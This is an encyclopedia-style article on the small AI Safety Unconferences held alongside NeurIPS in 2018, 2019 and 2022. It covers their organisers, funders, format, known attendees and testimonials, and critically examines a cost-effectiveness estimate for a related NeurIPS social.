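# The AI Safety Unconferences Held Alongside NeurIPS

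## How the series began, who organised it and who paid

The AI Safety Unconference was a one-day, informal meeting for people interested in AI safety. It took place alongside NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, in 2018, 2019 and 2022. Orpheus Lummis, an organiser from the AI safety community in Montréal, is the only person whose name recurs across the series. The meetings were small and few people wrote about them. The surviving records are mostly announcements, funding applications, a grantmaker's notes and a few testimonials, nearly all from people who ran, funded or enjoyed the event.

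NeurIPS is one of the largest yearly conferences in machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. According to Hauert's *Live Coverage of #NeurIPS2019* (2019), the 2019 conference brought more than 10,000 researchers and practitioners to Vancouver for a week of talks, panels, workshops, demonstrations and competitions.

AI safety research asks how to build AI systems that do what people want without causing serious harm. *Safe Machine Learning*, the description of a 2019 workshop at ICLR, another large machine learning conference, sorts the technical problems into specification, robustness and assurance. Specification means defining the system's purpose correctly. A typical failure is reward hacking, where a system finds a way to score well without doing the job. Robustness means designing the system to withstand disturbances,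 such as conditions it never met in training. Assurance means monitoring and controlling the system's activity. The Future of Life Institute's *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* (2019) includes interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, under assurance.

The ICLR event is also a fair example of an official workshop. Its organisers planned the structure beforehand, with one invited talk and one contributed talk in each of the three areas. At an unconference, participants propose and lead the sessions, and no programme committee chooses the speakers in advance. This makes it easier for outsiders to take part. A machine learning researcher who is curious about safety but has no paper on it to submit to a workshop can still suggest and run a discussion. The drawback is that the quality of the day depends heavily on who attends.

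The AI Safety Unconference was also held outside the official NeurIPS programme. It was neither a workshop selected by NeurIPS nor a social, which is an informal official gathering of a few hours inside the venue. Its organisers had to find their own room, participants and money.

### A precedent in machine learning

The format was already familiar to machine learning researchers. In 2016 OpenAI hosted the Self-Organizing Conference on Machine Learning (SOCML) at its new office, with the deep learning researcher Ian Goodfellow as lead organiser. The safety researcher Viktoriya Krakovna, who attended, recounted in *OpenAI Unconference on Machine Learning* (2016) that the schedule consisted mostly of two-hour blocks on broad topics such as reinforcement learning, moderated by volunteers. The format was meant to get people to present unfinished ideas as well as finished results.

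Krakovna, Nate Soares and Jelena Luketina moderated one of those blocks, on AI safety, which became a broad introductory question-and-answer session. The topics ranged from value alignment (giving an AI system goals that match human values) to the weaponisation of AI. Goodfellow raised adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a network misclassify them with high confidence. So at least some machine learning researchers would discuss safety if it was on the schedule. Krakovna preferred the smaller sessions to the crowded popular ones, and found both more interesting conversation and more noise than at other conferences.

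SOCML met again at Google's Toronto office on 30 November and 1 December 2018. Goodfellow organised it with Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, and Google's university relations team. *Self-Organizing Conference on Machine Learning 2018* (Atay, Khetarpal and colleagues, 2019), a set of notes compiled by volunteers, describes a format in which participants nominate topics and volunteer to moderate and take notes, and several hour-long sessions run at once. Attendance at the first day's sessions ranged from 5 people for autonomous vehicles to more than 40 for adversarial examples. Safety came up in sessions on other topics. The group on real-world reinforcement learning, for instance, worried about systems that learn by trial and error in settings like health care, where a bad experiment can hurt someone.

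NeurIPS held its workshops in Montréal within a week of the Toronto meeting. Nothing shows that the founders of the AI Safety Unconference modelled it on SOCML, so SOCML suggests only that there was interest in the format at the time.

### The three editions

| Edition | Date | Organisers on record | Funder | Partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montréal, 2018 | Last day of NeurIPS, or just after it | Orpheus Lummis, Vaughn DiMarco | Long-Term Future Fund (CAD 6,000) | Unknown |
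| Vancouver, 2019 | Alongside NeurIPS (8–14 December); exact day unknown | Orpheus Lummis | Unknown | Unknown |
| New Orleans, 2022 | 28 November | Orpheus Lummis, Mauricio H. Luduena | Nisan Stiennon (sum unknown) | Center for AI Safety |

### Montréal, 2018

The first edition's funding is the best documented, because its funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, publishes the reasoning behind its grants. The fund supports work on risks to humanity's long-term future and belongs to the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. *November 2018* (2018), the fund's report on that round of grants, records an award of CAD 6,000 (about USD 4,500) to Lummis and Vaughn DiMarco for an unconference on AI alignment, the part of safety work concerned with getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. The grant covered the full request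 and was the smallest of five in a round totalling USD 95,500.

The stated goal was networking and research among "a diverse audience of AI researchers with and without safety backgrounds". A meeting only for committed safety researchers would not have needed to be held alongside a machine learning conference.

The fund gave brief reasons for approving the proposal. Its managers compared it to a summer school on AI safety that they were funding in the same round. They had dealt directly with some of the organisers and thought well of the established alignment organisations due to take part, which they did not name. The decision was quick and rested more on the people involved than on the plan. The fund had kept its application process very short to finish before the year-end giving season, and it had received more than 50 requests from smaller projects. *Long Term Future Fund November grant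 decisions* (2018), a copy of the report on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists Alex Zhu, Helen Toner, Matt Fallshaw, Matt Wage and Oliver Habryka as its authors.

The grant also depended on the meeting going ahead. The fund understood that Lummis and DiMarco had not yet decided whether to hold it. The payout date was 30 November (29 November in the forum copy), and NeurIPS's *Workshops* (2018) lists official workshops on Friday 7 December. The first AI Safety Unconference was therefore still uncertain perhaps a week or two before it happened.

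Habryka confirmed the following spring, in the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019), that the meeting had taken place, and said he was happy with the grant. He placed it "just after NeurIPS", whereas the original report had put it on the last day. Neither source settles the date, because the original report described a plan and Habryka was writing from memory.

### Lummis, Krueger and the reading group at Mila

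Lummis came to this work through an AI safety reading group at Mila, the AI research institute in Montréal. The group connects Lummis with David Krueger, a machine learning researcher who was then at Mila and the Université de Montréal. Krueger was already visible in the field by early 2019. His slides in Krueger (2019), *Technical Workshop Summary*, summarise talks by safety researchers from OpenAI, DeepMind and several institutes, and he presented a paper on hidden incentives at the ICLR workshop. He is now an assistant professor at the Université de Montréal and a core member of Mila, where he works on reducing the risk of human extinction from AI, according to Mila's *David Scott Krueger*.

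Both existing descriptions of the reading group trace back to Lummis. In an application that Habryka quoted in the April 2019 report, Lummis called it "David Krueger's AI safety reading group at Mila" and listed taking part in it among plans for the coming months. Five years later, Horizon Events' *Non-profit facilitating progress in AI safety R&D through events* (2024), a funding proposal from Lummis's non-profit, included the group in the organisation's track record, dated 2018 and "with David Krueger". The application presents Krueger as the host and Lummis as a participant, while the proposal suggests something closer to joint work. The application is probably more reliable on who led the group, since Lummis wrote it at the time and had no track record to present in it.

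That application won Lummis USD 10,000 for study, not events. Lummis planned to learn current AI techniques and the safety literature before starting a doctorate. Habryka said he was less confident about this grant than any other he had recommended that round, because he did not know Lummis well. He recommended it partly because he wanted the alignment community in Montréal to grow, and thought it would help to have someone there who could organise events and also follow the technical work.

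It is unknown what part, if any, Krueger played in the 2018 and 2019 unconferences. The fund's report on the first meeting mentions only Lummis and DiMarco, and the later lists of editions don't name organisers. The only NeurIPS event known to have listed both Krueger and Lummis was an official social in 2022. The conference's listing for Krueger, Lummis and Clymer (2022), *ML Safety NeurIPS Social*, invites people interested in AI safety to a "semi-structured social meetup" in Room 394. Krueger also gave a talk, *Sources of Specification Failure*, at that year's official Workshop on Machine Learning Safety.

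### Vancouver, 2019, and the two years without a meeting

Very little is on record about the second edition. AI Safety Events (2023), a funding request from the organisation that Lummis was then running, lists an "AI Safety Unconference at NeurIPS 2019", and Horizon Events repeats the claim. The meeting was presumably in Vancouver, where NeurIPS (2019) scheduled the conference for 8 to 14 December. Lummis's role is inferred from the fact that both organisations list the meeting as their own past work. It is unknown whether DiMarco or anyone else helped.

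The sponsor is unknown too. Nothing in the Long-Term Future Fund's published grants suggests that it paid, although it would be the obvious guess after 2018. The April 2019 round had 21 recipients, and Lummis received only the study grant. In the November 2019 round, which paid out about two weeks before the conference, Habryka (2019) wrote up 13 of the 15 grants, none of them for an unconference. The money could still have come from one of the other two grants, another round that year, a private donor or the organisers themselves.

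Lummis's organisations list no edition for 2020 or 2021. Neither of them explains the gap.

### New Orleans, 2022

The series returned in 2022 with different backers. Orpheus (2022), posting under a first name only, announced the meeting on 7 November in *AI Safety Unconference NeurIPS 2022*. It was to be a day of discussions and short talks on Monday 28 November, near the convention centre in New Orleans. The invitation covered AI governance as well as technical problems, a broader scope than that of the 2018 grant, which had referred to alignment. The organisers were again working close to the date, announcing the event only three weeks ahead. Lummis's co-organiser this time was Mauricio H. Luduena, and DiMarco's name does not appear.

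The partner was the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit that does safety research and field-building, which means increasing the number, skill or connectedness of people in a field. It is unclear what the partnership involved. Orpheus acknowledges it in one sentence of the announcement and recommends the Center's introduction to AI risk as background reading, but credits the funding to someone else.

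The funder was Nisan Stiennon, a private individual. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *CLR Fund*, he received a grant of USD 81,000 in May 2021 for a year of theoretical research on what it means for two agents to cooperate, using game theory in which programs can read each other's source code. The fund's managers noted that he seemed to have strong ties to the AI safety community. Nothing connects the grant to the unconference, and Stiennon's reasons for paying have not been published. Admission was free, so his contribution presumably covered much of the cost of the venue and food.

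Both known funders belonged to the community already worried about AI risk. There is no evidence that a machine learning company, a university or NeurIPS paid for any of the meetings, which were meant partly to reach their researchers, but the 2019 sponsor is unknown and could have been one of them. The total cost of the series is also unknown. The CAD 6,000 for Montréal is the only published figure for any of the three editions, and AI Safety Events gave no accounts for the earlier meetings when it sought a larger grant in 2023.

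## How the day was run and who came

A detailed plan survives for only one of the three meetings, the one in New Orleans. Orpheus gave the timetable, admission rules and session types in the 2022 announcement. No account of the day has been published, so it is unclear how closely it followed the plan.

### Getting a place

The event was private, free and limited to 100 participants, and anyone who wanted to come had to fill in an application form. The organisers said only that it would be near the Convention Center and promised to send registered participants the exact address. They did not publish their admission criteria, so it is unclear whether they turned people away or used the form mainly to find out who was coming and how many.

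Admission was free. People already going to NeurIPS needed little more than a spare day to attend. Anyone else had to pay to travel to New Orleans, and the announcement included no offer of travel money.

The organisers also set up a chat room on Matrix, an open messaging network, where people could talk before and during the event. A reader who tried to join initially got an error message, and Lummis replied that he had forgotten to open the room.

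As background reading, Orpheus recommended the Center for AI Safety's introduction to AI risk, Krakovna's collection of safety resources, the Alignment Newsletter (a digest of research in the field) and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. A safety specialist would have known most of these already, so the organisers probably expected at least some newcomers.

### A complaint about short notice

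One tentatively interested forum reader asked whether many people had committed to come and what experience the organisers had with AI safety or research events. The reader wrote that the plan looked "worryingly vague and last-minute" and that they would need more evidence of "a critical mass of interested people" to justify committing.

Lummis apologised for not organising the event earlier and updated the announcement with information about the previous meetings in 2018 and 2019, testimonials from attendees, and the organisers' connections. This answered the question about experience but not the one about numbers. The reader could not come anyway, because the only flight that fitted the timetable had sold out.

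The worry was reasonable. The quality of an unconference depends on who attends, so people decide whether to go partly based on who else is going, and three weeks leaves little time for the list of participants to grow. The announcement names institutions with confirmed participants, but Lummis's reply did not mention them, so the announcement may not have listed them yet when the reader asked.

### From 9:00 to 16:00

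The day was to last seven hours. The right-hand column of this table shows how many back-to-back sessions would fit at the lengths the organisers set.

| Time | Activity | Sessions that fit in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00–9:30 | Opening and breakfast | – |
| 9:30–12:00 | Facilitated discussions and one-on-one meetings | 5 discussions of 30 minutes |
| 12:00–13:30 | Lightning talks and lunch | 9 talks of 10 minutes |
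| 13:30–15:30 | Facilitated discussions and one-on-one meetings | 4 discussions of 30 minutes |
| 15:30–16:00 | Closing | – |

Facilitated discussions took up most of the day. In each, a participant volunteered a topic and led a small group through it for half an hour. Several groups could meet at once, but the organisers did not say how many. In a group of ten, each person would have had about three minutes to speak. That would have let the group learn what its members worked on and where they disagreed, but not get far with a technical problem. Sessions at the Self-Organizing Conference on Machine Learning had lasted an hour or two. The shorter discussions let participants cover more topics and meet more people, which suited the meeting's stated aim of "valuable social interactions between participants".

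One-on-one meetings ran at the same time as the discussions, so participants had to choose between them. They used Swapcard, a conference app, to register for discussions and arrange meetings. The app was probably most useful to people who arrived knowing nobody, since they could ask a researcher for a meeting without an introduction. Krueger and colleagues recommended Swapcard for the same purpose at their official social that week.

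The lightning talks let people present something specific to a larger audience. Because the talks were at lunch, anyone who heard an interesting one could look for the speaker in the afternoon. The 90 minutes had room for nine talks at most, so if the event was full, the great majority of attendees could not have given one. The organisers provided a vegan breakfast and lunch, with drinks and snacks all day.

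The organisers set the date, the place, how the day was divided, the length of each kind of session and the guest list. Participants supplied the topics, led the discussions, gave the talks and chose whom to meet. To propose other kinds of activity, they had to contact the organisers. It is unclear whether the organisers vetted the discussions and talks that participants offered.

This gave participants less control than some unconferences do. *What we learned from running an Australian AI Safety Unconference*, a retrospective by the organisers of a later event, defines an unconference as one where attendees set both the programme and the format. In New Orleans, attendees set only the programme. *AI Safety Unconference Melbourne 2025*, the announcement of a one-day meeting, describes a looser method in which attendees pitch sessions beforehand or on the day and vote on them, and the schedule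 is built on the spot. The organisers still chose two speakers to open the day with short talks on technical progress and on policy.

Live voting lets a group respond to what its members care about that morning, but it takes time and tends to favour topics that are already popular. Fixed blocks with sign-up through an app save that time and let people plan their one-on-ones around the discussions they most want to join. Such planning depends on enough participants proposing sessions early, which was not guaranteed with three weeks' notice.

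### The thinner record of 2018 and 2019

A notice circulated in November 2019 gives some details of that year's meeting. The organisers scheduled it for Monday 9 December, from 10:00 to 18:00, an hour longer than the day in New Orleans. They asked people to register by 25 November, though the deadline was soft. The notice named David Krueger, Lummis and Gretchen Krueger, an AI policy researcher, so David Krueger evidently helped organise the second meeting, whatever part he played in the first.

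Anyone who spent the whole day at the unconference missed most of the NeurIPS tutorials, which ran that Monday in three two-hour blocks before the opening remarks and the first invited talk. This was probably a small loss for established researchers, since tutorials are mainly a way to learn about an unfamiliar area, but a larger one for students at their first NeurIPS.

The first meeting was planned for the last day of NeurIPS 2018, which was Saturday 8 December according to the conference's proceedings, *Advances in Neural Information Processing Systems 31* (2018). No timetable or admission rules survive from that year.

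There are no public session lists, discussion notes or participant numbers for either meeting. Horizon Events gives a registration figure for a later online event, but none for the three held beside NeurIPS. The 2022 event's Swapcard page repeats Orpheus's short description and mentions a code of conduct, but only people who log in can see the rest. The closest thing to a list of topics comes from the official social that week, for which Krueger and colleagues suggested subjects such as model interpretability, concrete threat models and AI governance, but nothing shows that the unconference discussed the same subjects.

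Atay and colleagues compiled notes in Toronto, which shows that notes would have been feasible. But AI safety unconferences normally lack such records, and the organisers of the Australian event wrote their retrospective partly because they had found so few others. Organisers of a private meeting also have some reason not to publish notes, since people may be more willing to share half-formed ideas if nobody is writing them down. Lummis and the other organisers have not said whether that was their reason.

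### Who came

Orpheus listed confirmed participants from these organisations in 2022:

- **Companies:** Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind
- **Universities:** Stanford, UC Berkeley, Toronto, Cambridge, New York University, ETH Zurich, Oxford and MIT
- **Research institutes:** Mila, the Vector Institute in Toronto and the Max Planck Institute

The list, which ended with "and more", shows that the meeting attracted interest from leading AI companies and from strong university departments in North America and Europe. But it covers people who had said they would come, and no record of actual attendance is public. It also gives no numbers, so some of these institutions may have sent only one person. ETH Zurich appears twice, once alone and once with the Max Planck Institute, which suggests that the organisers copied the affiliations from individual registrations.

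Affiliations also don't show what participants worked on. Someone from Stanford or MIT could have been a safety researcher, a machine learning researcher with a passing interest in safety, or a student deciding between the two. The list therefore can't show whether the 2022 edition had the mix of backgrounds the organisers wanted in 2018.

Apart from the organisers, the only attendees known by name are four people whose testimonials Horizon Events published. Stuart Armstrong and Adam Gleave came in 2018, Haydn Belfield in 2022, and Aaron Tucker in both years. No attendee of the 2019 meeting is known by name.

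The three people known to have taken part in 2018 already had ties to AI safety. Armstrong was a safety researcher at Oxford. Gleave was a graduate student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a safety research group at Berkeley. Tucker, the closest of the three to a newcomer, was an intern there. According to CHAI (2018), Gleave and Tucker were at NeurIPS to present a paper on inverse reinforcement learning, a method for working out what an agent is trying to achieve by watching what it does. Holding the unconference alongside NeurIPS made it easier for them to attend, since they were in Montréal anyway.

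Belfield had a background in policy. Future of Life Institute's *BAGI bios* (2019) describes him as academic programme manager at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, with a degree in philosophy, politics and economics, and says he had worked as a researcher for a member of the British shadow cabinet. So the invitation to people interested in governance reached at least one person who was not a machine learning researcher.

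Four people are too few to show much about the audience as a whole, especially since the organisers chose whose praise to publish. Someone from mainstream machine learning who found the day unhelpful and went back to other work would be unlikely to appear in this record.

### What the application and the cap gained and lost

The limit of 100 participants made the unconference tiny compared with NeurIPS. The main argument for staying small is that it makes conversations better. Krakovna's preference for the smaller sessions in 2016 supports this, though she liked them partly because diligent moderators wrote the important points on a whiteboard. But capping total attendance didn't guarantee small groups, since 60 of the 100 participants could have wanted to join the same discussion. To avoid that, the organisers relied on enough people volunteering to lead discussions, and perhaps on Swapcard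 sign-ups to show which ones would be crowded.

An application form can also protect a discussion by making sure that participants share some background. Krakovna's 2016 safety session, a broad introduction, was a good use of two hours with an audience new to the subject, but a similar introduction could easily take up an entire half-hour slot. In its 2023 funding request, Lummis's organisation, AI Safety Events, warned that poor execution could waste the time of "crucial people".

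Other organisers have set different entry requirements. A three-day unconference on AI strategy, planned for Blackpool in England just over a week before the Vancouver meeting, required every participant to have prior involvement in the subject, so that discussion could stay at a high level. *MAISU*, the announcement of a later online unconference, invited anyone who wanted to help prevent an AI-driven catastrophe, and let anyone add a session. The organisers managed the mix of backgrounds by asking participants to respect the narrower scope of each session. A meeting in a rented room can't admit everyone, but it could similarly label some discussions as introductory and others as advanced.

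There is also some evidence that newcomers help the experts. *TAISU 2019 Field Report* is an account by someone who had been thinking about AI safety for nearly 20 years and attended a small workshop before another unconference. The workshop led them to look at familiar problems "with fresh eyes", for which they particularly credited the participants with minimal experience of safety. This is one person's impression of a different kind of event, but it counts against the assumption that admitting beginners makes an event less useful for everyone else.

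For a meeting meant to bring machine learning and safety researchers together, capping attendance at 100 seems easier to defend than selecting strictly by experience. The organisers could have used the form to hold places for people with no safety background. It is unknown whether they did, and they could only choose from people who filled it in. The known announcements for 2019 and 2022 appeared in an AI alignment newsletter and on forums popular with people already worried about AI risk. If the organisers did not also advertise through machine learning channels, their choice of where to announce the meeting probably kept out more newcomers than the cap did.

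## What evidence there is that the meetings connected researchers

The direct evidence is one funder's brief assessment and the four testimonials that Horizon Events published. Lummis was using the testimonials to ask for money.

Three of the testimonials describe meeting people or hearing new ideas. Armstrong called the 2018 meeting "a great way to meet the best people in the area". Gleave met others there with shared research interests and particularly enjoyed the small discussion groups, which is the only recorded praise for a specific part of the format. Belfield found the 2022 meeting useful for keeping up with the field and "for launching collaborations". None of them identifies anyone they met, and Belfield doesn't say whether a collaboration began.

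Tucker's testimonial is the most specific. In connection with the 2022 meeting, Tucker wrote that the 2018 one had been "extremely helpful for meeting people working on AI Safety" and had played a large role in the decision to go to graduate school to work on the subject. Field-building is meant to produce results like this. But Tucker was already an intern at CHAI in 2018, so the meeting probably helped someone already in the field commit to it. It did not introduce a mainstream machine learning researcher to safety.

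None of the testimonials is clearly about the 2019 meeting, although Orpheus put the Armstrong and Gleave quotations under a heading that covered both 2018 and 2019 when advertising the 2022 edition.

Habryka of the Long-Term Future Fund, which funded the meeting, said he was happy with the 2018 grant. He mentioned "positive testimonials" that the fund had received, but didn't say how many there were, who wrote them or who collected them. He had also heard generally good reviews of Lummis's work, but had not yet had time to look into any of them in detail. His note is decent evidence that the meeting did not go badly, but weak evidence about whether it led to lasting connections, since he wrote it less than four months after the event and was judging a grant that his own fund had made.

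The organisers chose which praise to publish, so the testimonials can't show what the meetings did for a typical attendee. The people quoted also can't be sure what they would have done if they hadn't attended.

Even a survey of all participants only partly solves this problem, because people with strong feelings are more likely to answer. Arb Research had this difficulty when it assessed AI Safety Camp, a programme for aspiring safety researchers. Its preferred estimate was that the camp turned 7.9% of participants into safety researchers, but the figure was 1.6% (4 of 249 people) on the cautious assumption that the camp converted nobody who ignored the survey. Lummis's organisation surveyed participants in a later online event, but no survey of the three NeurIPS meetings is public.

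### How researchers have measured connections at other meetings

*Catalyzing collaborations* (2021) used a better method to find out whether meetings connect people. It examined Scialog, a series of three-day conferences run by a non-profit research funder, the Research Corporation for Science Advancement. Each conference brings together about 50 early-career scientists and 10 senior facilitators. The organisers assign participants to discussion groups of 8 to 10 and to smaller groups of 3 or 4, and participants then form teams to propose research projects. The study could therefore check whether people who had talked to each other were more likely to form teams. It covered 254 participants and 4,897 potential pairs of collaborators, and concluded that the assigned conversations influenced which teams formed.

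A follow-up, *Higher-order interactions at scientific conferences influence team formation* (2026), looked at groups of three. Across four conferences, 52 of the 113,960 possible groups formed a team, or about one in 2,200. So very few possible collaborations happen, even at meetings that are designed to produce them and end with a request for joint proposals.

If the New Orleans unconference was full, its 100 participants formed 4,950 pairs, about as many as in the Scialog data. Sign-ups on Swapcard could have given the organisers a partial record of who met whom. The results would have been harder to interpret, though, because participants chose their own discussions. Two people who picked the same topic and later wrote a paper together might have found each other anyway. Gleave and Tucker, for example, were already co-authors before the first unconference. The Scialog follow-up reduced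 this problem by using only the first conference in each series, when fewer participants knew each other.

### The ML Safety Social and the QARY

The closest thing to a measurement of the unconference is an estimate for a different event, the official ML Safety Social that Krueger and colleagues hosted at NeurIPS 2022. *NeurIPS 2022* (2022), an online list of conference sessions from Trustworthy ML Resources, gives the Social's time as 1 to 3 a.m. on Wednesday 30 November, presumably in Coordinated Universal Time. That would be 7 to 9 p.m. on Tuesday in New Orleans, the evening after the unconference.

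The estimate appears in the Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023). To compare the Social with other programmes, the Center defined a common unit of benefit, the quality-adjusted research year (QARY). One QARY is a year of research, or 2,000 hours, by a research scientist of average ability for the machine learning community. The scientist works at peak productivity, in the present, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs designed to fool a system). The Center also allows for the chance that a researcher will leave AI.

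To estimate a programme's benefit, the Center takes each participant's expected research time in every year for 60 years. It multiplies this by weights for the type of researcher, their ability, the relevance of their topic, their productivity, how far in the future the work falls and the probability that they are still in AI, then adds up the years. The benefit is the difference between the totals with and without the programme.

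The Center starts with an invented programme that costs $100,000 and reaches 100 researchers. Each would otherwise spend 60 years on topics irrelevant to safety, and the programme gives each a 1% chance of working on adversarial robustness instead. The benefit is 100 × 60 × 0.01, or 60 QARYs.

The Center then replaced the invented figures, a few at a time, with estimates for real events. This table shows the running total for the Social and for that year's official ML Safety Workshop after each change.

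| Estimates added | Social (QARYs) | Workshop (QARYs) |
|---|---|---|
| Cost and number of participants | 180 | 340 |
| Type of researcher | 400 | 710 |
| Ability and relevance of topic | 2,100 | 5,200 |
| Productivity, leaving AI and discounting of later work | 150 | 360 |

The figure of 180 is based on the same 1% chance, with only the cost and attendance changed. At 0.6 QARYs per person, it implies about 300 people. That attendance is plausible, since *AISN #28* (2023), the Center for AI Safety's newsletter reviewing its year, reports that roughly 300 researchers came to each of the safety socials the center helped organise at ICML and NeurIPS in 2023.

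The total rises to 400 because the Center counts a professor as ten scientists, and it believed a high proportion of those at the Social were professors. An engineer or a doctoral student counts as a tenth of a scientist. A student's weight rises to about 0.67 after graduation, an average over the jobs they might get.

The increase to 2,100 comes entirely from the relevance of people's research, because the Center assumed everyone had the same ability. On the Center's relevance scale, adversarial robustness scores 1. The Center assumed the Social raised the average participant's score by about 0.05, compared with 0.01 for the hypothetical programme, so the estimated benefit was about five times as large.

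The fall to 150 is mostly due to discounting. The Center for AI Safety values research done a year from now at 20% less than research done today. At that rate, 60 years of steady work are worth only about four and a half years of work done now, which alone would cut the total about thirteenfold. The Center argues that new research areas often grow exponentially, so people who join early have an outsized influence on their direction. It acknowledges that others might prefer later research, because the most useful safety work may require more advanced AI models to study.

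### Why the Social looked so cheap

The Social produced an estimated 150 QARYs for $5,200, or about 29,000 QARYs per $1 million. The workshop produced an estimated 360 QARYs for $110,000, or about 3,300 per $1 million. By these estimates, the Social was nearly nine times as cost-effective only because it cost so much less, since the workshop's benefit was more than twice as large.

Most of the workshop's budget was prize money. Dan H (2022) announced $50,000 for the best papers and another $50,000 for papers that explained how their work related to existential risk from AI, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. The Center for AI Safety also modelled a hypothetical workshop with $75,000 less in prizes. It estimated that this workshop would produce 250 QARYs for $35,000, or about 7,000 per $1 million, which closes part of the gap.

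The result is also fragile because the budget was very small. Only about $2,600 of the Social's cost varied with attendance. The Center found that higher labour costs could use up that money and leave the modelled event with no participants. It also warned that socials are much harder to scale than workshops or prizes, so spending $1 million on socials would not produce 29,000 QARYs.

### How far to trust the estimate

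The attendance figure for the Social is generous because the Center for AI Safety counted everyone who stayed for more than five minutes. Someone who left after ten minutes therefore counted the same as someone who talked about safety for two hours. The figure is also a very rough estimate. For the workshop, only people who engaged with at least one complete presentation were counted.

The Social would keep its lead over the workshop even without the extra weight for professors. Treating everyone as an ordinary scientist would cut the Social's benefit by a little over half, to about 70 QARYs, and the workshop's by about the same proportion.

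The assumed change in people's research topics is the weakest part. One reader ran the published code and calculated that the Social had about 310 attendees and produced about 0.5 QARYs per attendee, which the reader found surprisingly high for a single social. The 0.5 is the product of three assumed values: a 0.05 rise in relevance, 4.5 discounted years of work, and an average attendee who counts as 2.2 scientists.

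The reader also asked where the rise of 0.05 came from. In the code, nearly all of it comes from multiplying 0.2 by 100 and dividing the result among 400 attendees. The reader took this to mean that about 100 people had each shifted a little, and pointed out that 400 didn't match the 310 attendees elsewhere in the model. The 100 may instead be a relevance score, because the Center explained elsewhere that it multiplies the probability of working on each topic by that topic's relevance score. If so, the Center assumed that the equivalent of one-fifth of one researcher moved to a topic 100 times as relevant as adversarial robustness. That is a modest claim about how many people changed direction, but the estimate then depends almost entirely on a fraction of a person and a very high score. With a score of 10, the Social's benefit would fall to about 19 QARYs, though the workshop's would probably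 fall too.

Another reader asked how the authors had estimated the number of people who changed direction. One of the authors replied that they had asked practitioners with direct experience of the programmes what they believed, but called this "far from a perfect process" and said they would prefer to survey participants before and after. The author also argued that the ranking of the programmes did not depend much on these guesses, because the assumed effects differed only by a factor of about two, while the cost per participant differed by a factor of about twenty. The reader was not persuaded, and correctly pointed out that the ranking would change if workshops converted far more people than socials did. The assumed effects were similar across programmes because practitioners guessed that they were, and nobody had measured them.

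The Center for AI Safety calls its approach "not a robust method for estimating such an important parameter" and recommends comparing participants' research before and after an event with that of a control group. It also says the result could differ more than a thousandfold between two plausible views about which topics matter.

The Center was also evaluating its own programmes. Its staff and practitioners supplied the inputs, and the Center itself judged which research was relevant. All three programmes it assessed (the third was a prize competition) scored higher than paying a talented scientist to do safety research for a year, which it put at 170 QARYs per $1 million. This doesn't mean that the Center tilted the result. It published its code, invited others to propose rival models and described the analysis as "a starting point for discussion". But the Social's score is best read as a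 record of what the Center and the people it consulted believed.

### Why the figure does not carry over to the unconference

Lummis helped run both events, which took place in the same city on consecutive days but served different audiences. The Social was open to anyone at NeurIPS, while the unconference took applications from people already interested in safety. In the Center's model, the benefit of a social comes from attendees moving to more relevant topics, and people who already work on safety have less room to move. The model doesn't include the possibility that an event makes someone a better or more productive researcher, so the new perspectives that Gleave described would add little to the unconference's estimated value.

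Tucker's decision to go to graduate school is easier to express in QARYs. On the Center's weights, a five-year doctorate and a whole career spent on adversarial robustness, instead of something irrelevant to safety, are worth at most about 1.3 QARYs. That is less than the total for three average attendees at the Social, at 0.5 QARYs each. Tucker's topic might deserve a higher score, and the unconference might deserve only part of the credit. Even so, it is hard to believe that three people who dropped in on a social did as much for AI safety as one person who made a career of it, which is another reason to doubt the per-attendee figure.

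The costs differ as well. The Center for AI Safety put the Social's cost at about $15 per participant, which would cover little of the cost of a private room and a day's catering. The 2018 grant, about $4,500, was close to the Social's whole budget, but we can't calculate a cost per participant without an attendance figure.

Unconference participants had more time together, up to seven hours, so each may have gained more than the average visitor to the Social. Some people probably went to both events. If two researchers met at the unconference on Monday, talked again at the Social on Tuesday and later wrote a paper together, it would be hard to tell which event led to the paper, and the Center's model does not account for such overlaps.

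## What followed the 2022 meeting

Lummis tried to keep the series going. In 2023 AI Safety Events asked for between $25,000 and $100,000 to cover the second half of the year. It listed an unconference at NeurIPS 2023 first among the results it expected from even minimal funding. The money would pay for wages, venues, catering, and subsidies that could have helped people who were not already travelling to the conference. In the best case, the organisation hoped to start preparing events at ICLR and ICML, another large machine learning conference.

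The NeurIPS 2023 meeting almost certainly never happened. No announcement or report of it is public. When Horizon Events described its past work to funders in late 2024, it listed no NeurIPS unconference after 2022, though it would have had good reason to mention a fourth edition. It is unknown whether anyone funded the 2023 request. Lummis's organisation did carry out a cheaper part of the plan in late 2023, when it started a newsletter on AI safety events that grew to more than 1,000 subscribers.

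### From Blackpool to a virtual unconference

Lummis's next unconference was online and part of a series that other people had started. Linda Linsefors, an organiser of AI safety events, ran the Technical AI Safety Unconference (TAISU) over four days in August 2019 at the EA Hotel in Blackpool. Participants filled an empty schedule with talks and discussions. They needed some prior involvement in AI safety, such as a job at an established organisation or a good enough blog post, and they paid what they wanted towards a cost of £10 a day. The hotel's common rooms could hold little more than 20 people.

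One interested reader cared mostly about who else was coming, and asked for a page where people could pledge to attend if enough others did. The New Orleans organisers would face much the same worry three years later. The reader was promised a list of applicants who agreed to be named, updated every few days. This is a better answer than a list of institutions because readers can see whether the people they want to meet will be there.

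The pandemic forced the second TAISU online in May 2020. The organiser kept more or less the same format and mainly shortened the days, according to *I am excited to announce Web-TAISU! May 13-17, 2020* (2020). The next edition, in April 2021, was also online, and its announcement, *AISU 2021*, calls it the "3rd international AI Safety Unconference". That number is correct only if the NeurIPS meetings of 2018 and 2019 are excluded, so the organisers evidently regarded theirs as a separate series.

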